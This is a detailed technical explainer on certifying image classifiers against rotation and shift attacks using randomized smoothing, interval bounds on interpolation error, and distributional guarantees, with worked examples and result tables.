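A random search estimates how often the answer changes, which is useful if the rotations are roughly random. Someone sorting holiday photos taken with a tilted phone may only care that the label is nearly always right. BaseSPT suits this case well because it works with an existing network and takes seconds per picture.

An attacker needs to find only one angle at which the guarantee fails. Trying every tenth of a degree across the median MNIST range takes about 570 votes, or less than ten minutes at the speed in the first table. A developer can run the same search on test images and should do so before relying on BaseSPT. Even if the search finds no failures, the angles between the grid points remain untested, and the result does not guarantee anything about new images.

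BaseSPT is therefore a poor choice when someone will rely on the radius itself, for example to approve a system that reads traffic signs. GTSRB had no violations in any of these tests, but they used random search on only 30 of its images. Fischer and colleagues warn that regulators in particular need to understand exactly what a method certifies, so that they don't approve safety-critical systems based on a misconception.

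Training can make a heuristic defence stronger. Engstrom and colleagues drew 10 random transformations of each training image and trained on the one with the highest loss, which made training about six times slower. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 71% accuracy under their combined grid search without a vote, and 82% with one.

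## How a bound on the interpolation error becomes a certificate

BaseSPT treats the interpolation error as zero. The distributional and individual methods of Fischer and colleagues instead use an upper bound E on the Euclidean length of the error. The distributional method estimates E for a population of images, while the individual method calculates it from the received image. Both then turn E into a certificate in the same way.

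### Giving both images the same label

The proof for rotations fails only where it replaces the labels of the twice-rotated image T_β(T_γ(x)) with those of the once-rotated image T_{β+γ}(x).

Suppose that E bounds the difference for one image x and every pair of angles:

‖T_β(T_γ(x)) − T_{β+γ}(x)‖ ≤ E for all β and γ.

Suppose also that we have a classifier h whose label for each once-rotated image provably stays the same under any pixel change of length E or less. The twice-rotated image is within E of the once-rotated one, so h gives both the same label:

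h(T_β(T_γ(x))) = h(T_{β+γ}(x)).

Fischer and colleagues call this property interpolation invariance. The two images may differ in thousands of pixels, but the rest of the proof uses only their labels. Each angle z again has one fixed label, h(T_z(x)). The votes on the original and attacked images are the labels at angles drawn from bell curves centred on 0° and γ, so Theorem 3.2 gives the same radius as for a composable transformation.

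In the row of five pixels, the result of two half-pixel shifts was 0.61 away from the result of a single whole-pixel shift. If h is stable to changes of length 0.7, it must give both results the same label, but if it is stable only to changes of length 0.5, it might give them different labels.

### A vote inside the vote

Any classifier with a proven radius for pixel changes could serve as h. Fischer and colleagues use the pixel-noise smoothing of Cohen and colleagues, so there are two votes. The outer vote is over random angles with standard deviation σ. For each angle, an inner vote over pixel noise with standard deviation s decides the label of the rotated copy.

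To certify an image, the system first guesses the winning class A from a batch of copies with both random rotations and pixel noise. It then takes these steps:

1. It rotates the image by a random angle.
2. It makes thousands of noisy versions of this rotated copy, and the base classifier labels each of them.
3. It calculates a lower bound p on the share of class A. If the inner radius sΦ⁻¹(p) is at least E, the copy counts as a vote for A.
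4. It repeats this for 50 or 200 angles, calculates a lower bound on the share of angles that voted for A, and puts this bound into the formula for the outer radius.

With s = 0.3 and E = 0.55, for example, a rotated copy counts only if p is at least 96.7%.

A copy that fails the third step does not count as a vote for A, but it must still be counted in the total. If 10 of 50 copies fail and 38 of the other 40 vote "dog", the share for "dog" is 38/50 (76%) rather than 38/40 (95%). With σ = 30° and no allowance for sampling error, this reduces the radius from 49° to 21°.

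Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that leaving out failed copies can invalidate a certificate for pixel noise. The share of copies that pass a filter can change as the image changes, and the smoothing formula doesn't account for this. They tested an image classifier with a filter that kept only confident predictions. For 12 of 128 images, they confirmed that the answer changed within the supposedly certified radius. An outer vote that left out failed copies would have the same flaw, although they didn't study rotations.

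Each inner certificate can also fail by chance. With 50 outer copies, Fischer and colleagues allow each inner vote a failure probability of 0.0001, so the chance that any of the 50 fails is at most 0.005. They allow another 0.004 for the outer vote and 0.001 for the test of the error bound. The total is 0.01, so the certificate has 99% confidence.

### From the received image back to the original

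Suppose the receiver gets x′ = T_γ(x) and knows only that γ is between −30° and 30°. The receiver rotates x′ by random angles β and labels the results. Each T_β(x′) is within E of T_{β+γ}(x), the original image rotated once. If the inner vote certifies the label of T_β(x′) for perturbations of length up to E, then T_{β+γ}(x), which the receiver never sees, has the same label.

The receiver therefore samples the labels of rotated versions of the original, at angles centred on γ. A vote on the original would sample the same labels at angles centred on 0°. The theorem limits how many votes class A can lose when the centre moves from γ to 0°. If the certified radius is more than 30°, A also wins the vote on the original, whatever angle the attacker used.

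This doesn't require the receiver to recover x. Rotating x′ back by γ gives an image that may differ from x by at most E. In the row of five pixels, shifting back gave (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0) instead of (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). These two rows are also 0.61 apart, so an inner classifier that is stable to perturbations of that length gives both the same label.

The radius has to cover the whole attack range because the receiver doesn't know γ. If the attacker can shift the image by up to one pixel along each axis, the longest shift is diagonal, so the radius must exceed √2 ≈ 1.41 pixels. The certificate also holds only for attacks within the range used to calculate E. If E was calculated for angles of up to 30°, a radius of 50° certifies only rotations of up to 30°.

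The harder condition to meet is that the bound E must hold for the original image, which the receiver doesn't have. The distributional and individual methods meet this condition differently, so their guarantees differ.

### A bound that holds for most angles

It is hard to compute a tight bound that holds for every smoothing angle. Fischer and colleagues therefore allow the error to exceed E for a small share ρ_E of the random angles:

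P(‖ε(β, γ, x)‖ ≤ E) ≥ 1 − ρ_E for every γ in the attack range, where β ~ N(0, σ²).

ρ_E is different from the failure probability α. α is the chance that an unlucky sample leads to a false certificate. ρ_E is a share of votes that we can't rely on even with infinitely many samples. We account for it by reducing the radius.

In the worst case, all of the unreliable votes for class A should have gone to the runner-up. We therefore subtract ρ_E from A's share and add it to the runner-up's:

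r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A − ρ_E) − Φ⁻¹(p_B + ρ_E)).

With σ = 30°, p_A = 0.90, p_B = 0.10 and ρ_E = 0.05, the radius is 15° × (1.036 + 1.036) ≈ 31.1°, compared with 38.4° without the correction. For the distributional method, Fischer and colleagues set ρ_E to 0.001, which would reduce the radius by less than 0.2° in this example.

The formula subtracts the unreliable votes before shifting the bell curve. This order is right for a received image x′, because the unreliable votes are in the vote on x′ and the curve then shifts to the original. For a known original, they are in the vote on the attacked image, so we could subtract them after the shift, which would give a radius of about 34.7° in the example. When p_B = 1 − p_A and p_A − ρ_E is at least one half, the formula never gives a larger radius than subtracting after the shift would, so it is also safe for a known original.

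### The price of a large error bound

A larger E requires a larger inner radius, but the number of noisy copies limits this radius. Even if all n copies agree, it is at most sΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For ImageNet, Fischer and colleagues used 2,500 noisy copies for each angle, pixel noise of 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.0001. Since 0.0001^(1/2500) ≈ 0.9963 and Φ⁻¹(0.9963) ≈ 2.68, a unanimous vote certifies a length of at most about 1.34. This is just short of 1.35, one of the error bounds they tested. For that test they raised the noise to 0.55, which increases the limit to 1.47. About 2,650 copies with the old noise would also have reached 1.35, but only if every copy agreed.

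The table gives their settings for the distributional method under rotation. The limits in the sixth column follow from the formula.

| Dataset | Pixel noise s | Outer copies | Noisy copies for each | Network evaluations | Largest possible inner radius | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 200 | 10,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 50 | 15,000 | 750,000 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
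| ImageNet | 0.50 | 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | 1.34 | 0.95 or 1.20 |
| ImageNet | 0.55 | 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | 1.47 | 1.35 |

The initial guess of the winning class takes another 10,000 evaluations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 200 on ImageNet.

As E approaches the limit, the inner vote has to be almost unanimous. With pixel noise of 0.5, about 40 of the 2,500 copies can disagree if E = 0.95, but only 5 if E = 1.20. With noise of 0.55 and E = 1.35, only 3 can disagree.

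The ImageNet total of 125,000 evaluations is only a quarter more than the 100,000 noisy copies that Cohen and colleagues used for a single pixel-noise certificate. The system splits its evaluations among 50 inner votes, so each vote has far fewer samples.

The number of copies in the outer vote also limits the certificate. With σ = 30° and ρ_E = 0.001, 50 copies certify at most about 37.5° even if they all agree, and a 30° certificate allows only one of them to fail. With 200 copies, the limit is about 57°, and about 18 copies can fail at 30°. Using more angles could therefore let the system certify more images, but each angle requires another complete inner vote.

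More pixel noise has a different drawback, because the base classifier has to recognise objects through it. The networks that Fischer and colleagues trained for both rotations and pixel noise correctly classified 56% of unaltered images on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet, compared with 91% and 76% for the standard networks they used with BaseSPT.

### Reducing the error with a vignette and blur

Without preprocessing, the interpolation error would be far too large for this method. Fischer and colleagues first black out the edges of the picture with a vignette, which is circular for rotations and rectangular for shifts. They then blur the picture with a filter five pixels wide and add the pixel noise. To test how much each step helps, they measured the largest rotation error they could find with and without it:

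| Preprocessing | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.51 | 18.17 | 75.69 |
| Vignette only | 2.47 | 2.66 | 9.25 |
| Blur only | 0.36 | 6.08 | 70.66 |
| Vignette and blur | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

These are the largest errors in a sample, so larger ones may exist, but the differences are big enough to make the conclusion clear. To absorb an error of 75.69 with 2,500 noisy copies, the pixel noise would need a standard deviation of about 28, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which would make any picture unrecognisable.

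Rotating a photograph by 30° and then back turns its corners black, while rotating it once by 0° leaves them intact. The difference between the two images can therefore be large even though both are upright. The vignette removes this difference by blacking out the corners in both. It has no effect on the blurred MNIST digits because their corners are already black.

Blurring helps because much of the remaining error alternates between neighbouring pixels. In the row of pixels, the error was 0.25, −0.5, 0.25. Suppose the row continues with black pixels on both sides, and we replace each pixel with half of its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. The error then becomes 0.0625, 0, −0.125, 0, 0.0625, and its length falls from 0.61 to 0.15. The same blur leaves the inside of a large white area unchanged. Fischer and colleagues report that without the blur, the share of images they could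 certify with the individual method drops to 11%.

The proof still holds with preprocessing because we can treat the preprocessing as the first stage of the inner classifier. If V denotes the vignette and blur together, the error bound has to cover the difference between V(T_β(T_γ(x))) and V(T_{β+γ}(x)), and the inner vote has to be stable to changes in the output of V. The system must apply the same V when it estimates the error and when it classifies images, so the certificate doesn't carry over to the same network without V.

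The preprocessing does lose information, though. A circular vignette that just touches the edges of a square image removes about 21% of its area, so an object in a corner may disappear completely. The blur removes fine texture. Fischer and colleagues measured how this affected their base networks' accuracy on unaltered test images. MNIST accuracy stayed at 98%. One CIFAR-10 network fell from 75% to 70%, mostly because of the vignette, and the ImageNet network fell from 38% to 32% because of the blur. The other CIFAR-10 network improved from 34% to 56% with the preprocessing, probably because its training images also had a vignette.

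### Better inner classifiers since 2020

Fischer and colleagues say that the base classifier's robustness to pixel changes limits their method most, and that any progress there would directly improve the method. Researchers have since made considerable progress, especially on ImageNet.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to remove most of the noise before classification, and trains the classifier on the cases where the diffusion model's errors harm its predictions most. On 100 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 64% at radius 1.0 and 56% at radius 1.5. The largest error bound in the table above, 1.35, lies between these radii. A classifier this robust could tolerate the interpolation error on many more images, or allow a larger E.

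There is less to gain on CIFAR-10, where the error bound is only 0.55. At radius 0.5, Hedayatnia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 62.8% for their method and list 63.4% for SmoothAdv, the 2019 training method that Fischer and colleagues already used. Hedayatnia and colleagues' method is better at larger radii, with 46.6% compared with 39.6% at radius 1.0.

These figures are for changes to pixel values and don't measure how well the classifier would do on rotated copies. With σ = 30°, two or three of the 50 random angles are typically beyond 60°. Since a 30° certificate allows only one copy to fail, the inner classifier usually has to be very robust even on pictures rotated that far. The diffusion model would also have to handle the blur and the black border. A better network doesn't change the limit of 1.34 for noise of 0.5 and 2,500 copies, but it helps by staying accurate when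 we add more noise.

Another approach is to choose the noise level separately for each image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses one smoothed classifier to pick the noise level and another to pick the class. The certificate holds up to the smaller of their two radii, and their failure probabilities add. On ImageNet, the paper reports improvements of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The method takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. The improvement might be smaller for rotations, because a big advantage of the method is that it works well at both small and large radii. Here the inner vote needs only one radius, E, and we can choose the noise to suit it.

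We could also do without the inner vote. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks with a strict limit on how fast the output can change as the pixels change. In the simplest case, there are two classes and the sign of the output decides between them. If the output is 2 and can change by at most 1 for each unit of pixel change, no pixel change shorter than 2 can alter the class. Each rotated copy would then need only one evaluation, so 50 evaluations could replace 125,000, with no inner sampling error. *LipNeXt* scales these networks to between one and two billion parameters and improves certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at radius 1 over earlier networks of this kind. These results are also for pixel changes, so we don't know how many rotated copies such a network could certify.

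*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling used to estimate the vote with a formula based on a linear approximation of the network near the image, and reports nearly tenfold faster certification. But the inner vote needs a lower bound on class A's share, and an approximation can overestimate that share. Unless we can also bound the approximation error, the result would be another heuristic guarantee.

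## The distributional guarantee: one error bound for a population of images

To certify a received image, we need an error bound E that holds for the original, which the receiver doesn't have. In DistSPT^D, the distributional method of Fischer and colleagues, developers measure the interpolation error on a sample of untouched images before deployment and choose an E that bounds the error for nearly all of them. The system then uses this E for every new image, assuming the image comes from the same population. The D in the name stands for this population, or data distribution.

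### The share of images that the bound covers

Fischer and colleagues write q_E for the share of images for which the bound holds:

q_E = P_x( P_β( max over γ in Γ of ‖ε(β, γ, x)‖ ≤ E ) ≥ 1 − ρ_E ).

Here x is a random image from the population, β is a random smoothing angle and Γ is the attack range.

For each image and smoothing angle, the worst-case interpolation error is the largest error that any attack angle produces. With ρ_E = 0.001, an image counts as covered if this worst-case error stays within E for at least 99.9% of the smoothing angles. The share of covered images is q_E.

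Because the maximum is taken first, the bound holds against an attacker who knows the image and picks the worst angle for it. It would hold even if the attacker knew each smoothing angle in advance, which is a stronger guarantee than the certificate needs. But the image is random, so a high q_E guarantees nothing about the worst image.

The formula also distinguishes images with large errors at a few angles from images with large errors at every angle. Suppose the error exceeds E for 1% of all image-angle pairs. If this happens at 1% of the angles for each image, we could set ρ_E to 0.01 and certify every image with a slightly smaller radius. But the 1% may instead come from images whose error exceeds E at every angle, and no useful ρ_E would make their certificates valid.

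The neural network doesn't appear in the formula, so developers can retrain or replace the network without measuring the error again, as long as they keep the same σ, vignette and blur.

### Bounding the worst attack angle

Fischer and colleagues use interval analysis, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, because trying many attack angles could miss the worst one. They put the whole range of attack angles into the rotation at once. Each pixel of the result is then a range that contains its value for every angle in Γ, and these ranges give an upper limit on the length of the error.

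Suppose the attacker can shift the earlier row of five pixels, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), right by 0.4 to 0.6 pixels. After the attack, the third and fourth pixels both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. A smoothing shift of 0.5 then puts the last three pixels in the ranges 0.2 to 0.3, 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.3. A single shift by the total, 0.9 to 1.1 pixels, gives 0 to 0.1, 0.9 to 1 and 0 to 0.1. The three differences are at most 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3, so the length of the error is at most √(0.09 + 0.36 + 0.09) ≈ 0.73.

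The true maximum is 0.61, for an attack of half a pixel. The interval bound is higher because it includes combinations of pixel values that never occur. For example, it allows the third and fourth pixels both to be 0.6 after the attack, although they always add up to 1. Splitting the attack range reduces the overestimate. If we bound the shifts from 0.4 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.6 separately and keep the larger result, the bound falls to 0.67. Using more pieces brings it closer to 0.61 but takes more computation.

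### Choosing E and testing it

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Fischer and colleagues went through these steps:

1. They sampled the error on 1,000 images from the training set and noted the largest value, which was 0.36 for MNIST and 0.51 for CIFAR-10.
2. They set E somewhat higher, at 0.45 and 0.55.
3. With E fixed, they tested 1,000 images with 8,000 random smoothing angles each, and checked whether the interval bound stayed within E.
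4. For each image, they calculated a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the share of good angles. The image counted as covered if this bound was above 99.9%.
5. From the number of covered images, they calculated a lower bound on q_E with 99.9% confidence.

The test needs images that played no part in choosing E, since E covers those by construction.

If the true share of covered images were q, all 1,000 images would pass with probability q^1000, which falls to 0.001 at q ≈ 0.9931. A perfect score therefore supports a q_E of at least about 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. One failure reduces the bound to about 0.991, and two reduce it to about 0.989. Showing that q_E is at least 0.999 at the same confidence would take about 6,900 images without a failure.

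An uncovered image might also pass by luck, and Fischer and colleagues correct for this. The correction can be very small, because the probability that an uncovered image has 8,000 good angles in a row is at most 0.999^8000, or about 0.0003.

The ImageNet results show why a separate test is necessary. The largest error in the first sample was 0.91, but an E of 0.95 gave a q_E of only 0.75. The first sample probably included too few angles per image to find the largest errors.

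A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Fischer and colleagues objected that the guarantee seems laborious to compute because it must hold over the entire, unknown data distribution. The computation is laborious because 1,000 images with 8,000 angles each require 8 million interval bounds, and splitting the attack range multiplies this number. The number of bounds doesn't grow with the population, since 1,000 random images support the same conclusion about a population of any size.

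### Three probabilities

A DistSPT^D certificate involves three probabilities that are easy to confuse. The values below are for MNIST.

| Probability | Value | What varies | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 1 − α | 0.99 | The random angles and pixel noise in one certification | An unlucky sample leads to a false certificate |
| ρ_E | 0.001 | The smoothing angle, for one image | Up to 0.1% of the votes are unreliable, and the radius formula allows for this |
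| q_E | 0.99 | The image | Up to 1% of images have errors too large for the certificate |

The confidence 1 − α means the same as in the pixel-noise certificates of Cohen and colleagues. For a random image, the probability of a false certificate is at most about 2%, with 1% from sampling and 1% from images the error bound does not cover.

If we certify the same image again with new random draws, a sampling failure will probably disappear, but an E that is too small for that image will still be too small.

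The developers estimate q_E only once, so a mistake in the estimate affects every later certificate.

### Results for rotation

The table gives the certified accuracy of DistSPT^D at four radii. The values come from the 2021 correction of the paper, which fixed a programming error. Restricted ImageNet is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The attack range is ±90° for MNIST and ±30° for the other datasets.

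| Dataset | E | q_E | Outer copies | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.45 | 0.99 | 200 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 50 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 200 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 351 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.20 | 0.97 | 50 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 101 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.35 | 0.99 | 50 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 100 |
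| ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.75 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 100 |
| ImageNet | 1.20 | 0.97 | 50 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 101 |
| ImageNet | 1.35 | 0.99 | 50 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 100 |

On MNIST, the certified accuracy is still 0.75 at 50°. On CIFAR-10, using 200 angles instead of 50 raises the certified accuracy at 30° from 0.19 to 0.25, but takes about four times as long.

The certified accuracy at 30° is 0.50 on Restricted ImageNet and 0.06 on full ImageNet, with the same E of 1.35 and the same image size. The difference comes mainly from the base classifiers, which were right on 78% and 38% of unaltered images, respectively.

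In the three ImageNet rows, certified accuracy at 30° falls from 0.12 to 0.06 as q_E rises from 0.75 to 0.99. A higher q_E requires a larger E, so each inner vote has to be closer to unanimous.

The row with 0.12 is less attractive than it looks because q_E is a share of all images, not of the certified ones. With q_E = 0.75, up to 25% of images may be uncovered. Only 12% are correct and certified at 30°, so E could in principle fail for every one of them. With q_E = 0.99, at most 1% of images are uncovered, which could be up to a sixth of the 6% that are certified. On MNIST, at most about 1.2% of the certified images are uncovered. The actual overlap between uncovered and certified images is probably smaller, because finely textured images tend to have large interpolation errors and may also be harder to certify.

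Shifts on MNIST were harder to certify than rotations. With E = 0.65 and an attacker who can shift the digit by up to two pixels along each axis, certified accuracy was 64% at radius 0 and 49% at radius √2. Covering the whole attack range would take a radius of 2.83.

### Certifying received images

DistSPT^D can also certify an image that may already have been attacked. Fischer and colleagues adversarially rotated 100 MNIST images by up to 30° and gave the system only the rotated versions. For 91 of them, it returned the correct class and certified that the original had the same class.

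This is higher than the 85% in the table, but 100 images are too few to show a real difference. The 95% confidence interval for 91 out of 100 is about 84% to 96%, which includes 85%.

Each of the 91 certificates depends on E holding for an original image that the system never received. The test of q_E makes this likely for a random MNIST digit, but the system cannot confirm it from the received image.

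Fischer and colleagues also tried the method on recordings of spoken commands, where volume changes compose except for rounding and clipping. They estimated a q_E of about 0.75 for E = 0.005 and volume changes of up to 3 decibels, with ρ_E = 0.05. On 100 recordings, the certified accuracy was 0.92 at 1 decibel and 0.83 at 3 decibels. They also list 0.69 at 4 decibels, but this isn't a valid certificate because they estimated E only for changes of up to 3 decibels.

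### Ten random angles in place of the worst one

Interval analysis over the attack range was too slow for so many large images, so for ImageNet, Fischer and colleagues took the maximum over ten random attack angles instead of all of them. They acknowledge that the certificate then formally holds only against random attacks, such as worst-of-k with k = 10. This limitation applies to all five ImageNet and Restricted ImageNet rows in the table.

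An attacker who searches more carefully might find an angle that the test missed. Suppose that for one image, the error exceeds E at 2% of the smoothing angles when the attack angle is in a band 0.02° wide. A set of ten random attack angles from a 60° range has about a 1 in 300 chance of hitting this band. Over 8,000 smoothing angles, we expect about 27 hits and 0.5 violations, so the test would probably find no violations. But an attacker who aims at the band can make as many as 2% of the votes unreliable, while the radius formula allows for only 0.1%.

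The band in this example is extremely narrow, because 80,000 random attack angles would almost certainly hit a wider one. Fischer and colleagues also report that the interval method gives similar values in practice. So the ImageNet figures may well be close to the truth, but the formal guarantee is much weaker than on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Bicubic interpolation

All of these bounds are for bilinear interpolation. Many programs use bicubic interpolation instead, which calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones and keeps edges sharper. Fischer and colleagues measured q_E for it:

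| Dataset | E | q_E, bicubic | q_E, bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.50 | 0.99 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.10 | 0.99 | – |
| ImageNet | 1.20 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | 2.50 | 0.99 | – |

On MNIST, Fischer and colleagues certified 90 of 100 images at 30°, almost as many as the 91 certified with bilinear interpolation. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the E needed for a q_E of 0.99 about doubles. It then exceeds the largest E that the inner votes can certify with the settings for bilinear interpolation, which is at most 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and 1.47 on ImageNet.

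The attacker may also use different software from the receiver. If the attacker rotates the picture with bicubic interpolation and the receiver then rotates it with bilinear interpolation, neither column of the table applies.

### Marginal and conditional guarantees

Statisticians have studied the difference between a guarantee for a population and a guarantee for an individual in conformal prediction. These methods return a range or set of answers, and guarantee that it contains the true answer with, say, 95% probability. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. With marginal coverage, 95% of the predicted ranges contain the true value, on average over all patients who might come to the clinic. The ranges might still be wrong for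 every patient under 25, if they are right more than 95% of the time for older ones. With conditional coverage, the probability is at least 95% for each patient, whatever their age and history.

q_E is marginal in this sense. It is an average over images, and it doesn't tell us whether E holds for a particular one.

Marginal coverage also averages over the data used for calibration, so it doesn't rule out an unusual calibration batch that makes nearly all later predictions wrong (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). DistSPT^D is stronger in this respect. Suppose we knew the error of each image exactly and set E to the largest of 1,000. A new image's error would exceed E with probability at most 1 in 1,001, because each of the 1,001 images is equally likely to have the largest error. But that probability is an average over all the samples we might have drawn. For the sample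 we have, we can be 99.9% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.7%.

The test of q_E gives this second kind of assurance. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, calls it training-conditional, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the failure rate on new examples is at most ε. A perfect score on 1,000 images corresponds to ε = 0.007 and δ = 0.001. DistSPT^D estimates q_E from held-out examples, and Vovk adds that such error estimates are "not example conditional at all".

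More calibration data wouldn't turn a marginal guarantee into a conditional one. Vovk proves that, without assumptions about the data, a method that predicts a range for a number can guarantee coverage for each individual only if its ranges are usually infinitely long. This result doesn't apply to individuals whose exact features have a positive probability of recurring. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives a similar impossibility result in another way.

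An individual guarantee for rotations is still possible. Anyone who has the original image can calculate a bound on its interpolation error, whereas a patient's response to a drug is uncertain even if the doctor knows everything in the file. The receiver doesn't have the original, so an individual guarantee must be based on information in the received image.

### A group for which the bound always fails

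Suppose that 1% of the images in a population show fences, brick walls and other fine patterns, and that E is too small for all of them. Across the population, q_E can still be 0.99, but a user who photographs only brick walls would get certificates that are never valid. Vovk makes the same point about a predictor that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women, where the average error rate of 5% is not the rate for either group.

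Barber and colleagues show that if the overall failure rate is 1 − q_E and a group makes up a share s of the population, the failure rate within the group is at most (1 − q_E)/s. With q_E = 0.99, this bound is 10% for a group that makes up a tenth of the population, but 100% for a group that makes up a hundredth.

A perfect score on 1,000 randomly sampled images would effectively rule out a group of images that makes up 1% of the population and always fails, since the sample has only about a 0.004% chance of including none of them. For a group that makes up 0.1%, that chance is 37%.

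Restricted ImageNet is one such group. Fischer and colleagues reused the E from full ImageNet because Restricted ImageNet is a subset of it, and the table lists the same q_E for both. But a subset can have a higher failure rate than the whole. If the ten classes made up a fifth of ImageNet, a q_E of 0.99 for the whole would guarantee only 0.95 for the subset, and 0.97 would guarantee only 0.85.

Developers can avoid this by testing important groups separately. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes coverage for chosen groups as perhaps the simplest way to relax the impossible demand for individual coverage. For DistSPT^D, developers would estimate E and q_E from images of one group only. If a rare group has only 100 test images and all of them pass, the lower bound on its q_E is about 0.93. The receiver must also be able to tell which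 group an image belongs to after an attack. Camera type would work if the receiver knows it from a reliable source, but object class wouldn't, because it is what the system has to predict.

Guaranteeing coverage in every possible group is much harder. Barber and colleagues show that a method can't do much better than raising the overall coverage until the lemma guarantees the target coverage in even the smallest group. For 99% coverage in every group that makes up at least 1% of the population, the lemma requires a q_E of 0.9999. Testing this would take about 69,000 images without a failure, and the system could certify fewer images because E would be larger.

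### An attacker who chooses the image

Under DistSPT^D, the attacker can choose the angle but not the image. For example, q_E applies if an attacker rotates a random driver's photo of a random traffic sign, but not if the attacker chooses which photo to submit.

An attacker can easily find uncovered images if there are any. The interpolation error doesn't depend on the network, so the attacker needs only the receiver's rotation software and preprocessing. If 1% of images are uncovered, a collection of 1,000 will contain about ten, and the attacker can calculate which ones. The attacker can also create an image with as much fine detail as possible, and that image may not be in the population.

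The classifier may still label an uncovered image correctly under attack. The attacker has to find an angle that changes enough votes, and the networks in these tests were trained against both rotations and pixel noise. But the certificate no longer rules out a wrong answer, so DistSPT^D is only a heuristic defence for that image.

### Data that change after calibration

The estimate of q_E also assumes future originals come from the same population as the calibration images. Conformal prediction needs a similar assumption. Barber and colleagues require the calibration and test examples to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. This assumption fails if the images change over time.

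Suppose a company calibrates the system with q_E = 0.99 and then replaces a fifth of its cameras with sharper ones. If E fails for half of the new cameras' pictures, the share of covered images falls to about 0.89. The system still issues certificates with the old q_E, and the vote shares and radii may look normal.

Fischer and colleagues didn't test changes of this kind, but their bicubic results show how sensitive q_E can be. On CIFAR-10, changing only the interpolation method reduced q_E from 0.99 to 0.27 at the same E.

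Developers can measure q_E again without retraining the network, but they need untransformed images from the new source. They can't use recent images from the running system, because an attacker may already have rotated some of them.

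## Certified accuracy on known test images, and why it does not certify a new input

DistSPT^D uses one error bound for a whole population, so the images with the largest interpolation errors determine the bound for all of them. Developers measuring a classifier's robustness have the original test images, so they can avoid this by bounding each image's error separately. Fischer and colleagues call this variant DistSPT^x, where x is the known original image.

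Both variants are distributional, but in different senses. DistSPT^D applies an error bound to new images, whereas DistSPT^x applies only an average, the certified accuracy on the test set.

### A separate bound for each test image

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, DistSPT^x certifies a test image in three steps:

1. It draws 100 random smoothing angles and uses interval analysis to bound the error over the whole attack range. It sets E to 1.1 times the largest value.
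2. It draws another 400 smoothing angles and counts how often the error stays within E. This gives an upper limit on ρ_E for this image, with 99.9% confidence.
3. It runs the outer and inner votes and puts the vote shares and ρ_E into the radius formula.

Formally, this is DistSPT^D for a population of one image, so q_E is 1. Each certificate still has a 1% chance of failing because of an unlucky sample, but the bound no longer excludes a share of images.

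On CIFAR-10, the average E is 0.34, compared with 0.55 for the whole population. The 0.34 could probably be lower, because the program stops refining the interval bound once the largest value falls to 0.3, or after two minutes. Since 1.1 × 0.3 = 0.33, which is close to the average, the average may depend more on this stopping rule than on the images.

The drawback is a larger ρ_E. Even if all 400 angles pass, we can only bound ρ_E by about 0.017, compared with 0.001 for DistSPT^D, which tested 8,000 angles per image. With σ = 30° and 50 outer copies, one failed copy then reduces the radius to 29.7°, so all 50 must pass for a 30° certificate. Fischer and colleagues report that in practice the smaller E compensates for the larger ρ_E.

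### Results

The table gives the certified accuracy of DistSPT^x under rotation. The last two columns give the seconds per image for bounding the error and for the votes.

| Dataset | Attack range | Outer copies | Average E | 10° | 20° | 30° | Error bound (s) | Votes (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±50° | 200 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 53 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10 | ±30° | 50 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 82 | 92 |
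| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 50 | 0.34 | 0.37 | – | – | 51 | 93 |
| ImageNet | ±30° | 50 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 74 | 100 |
| ImageNet | ±30° | 200 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 74 | 397 |

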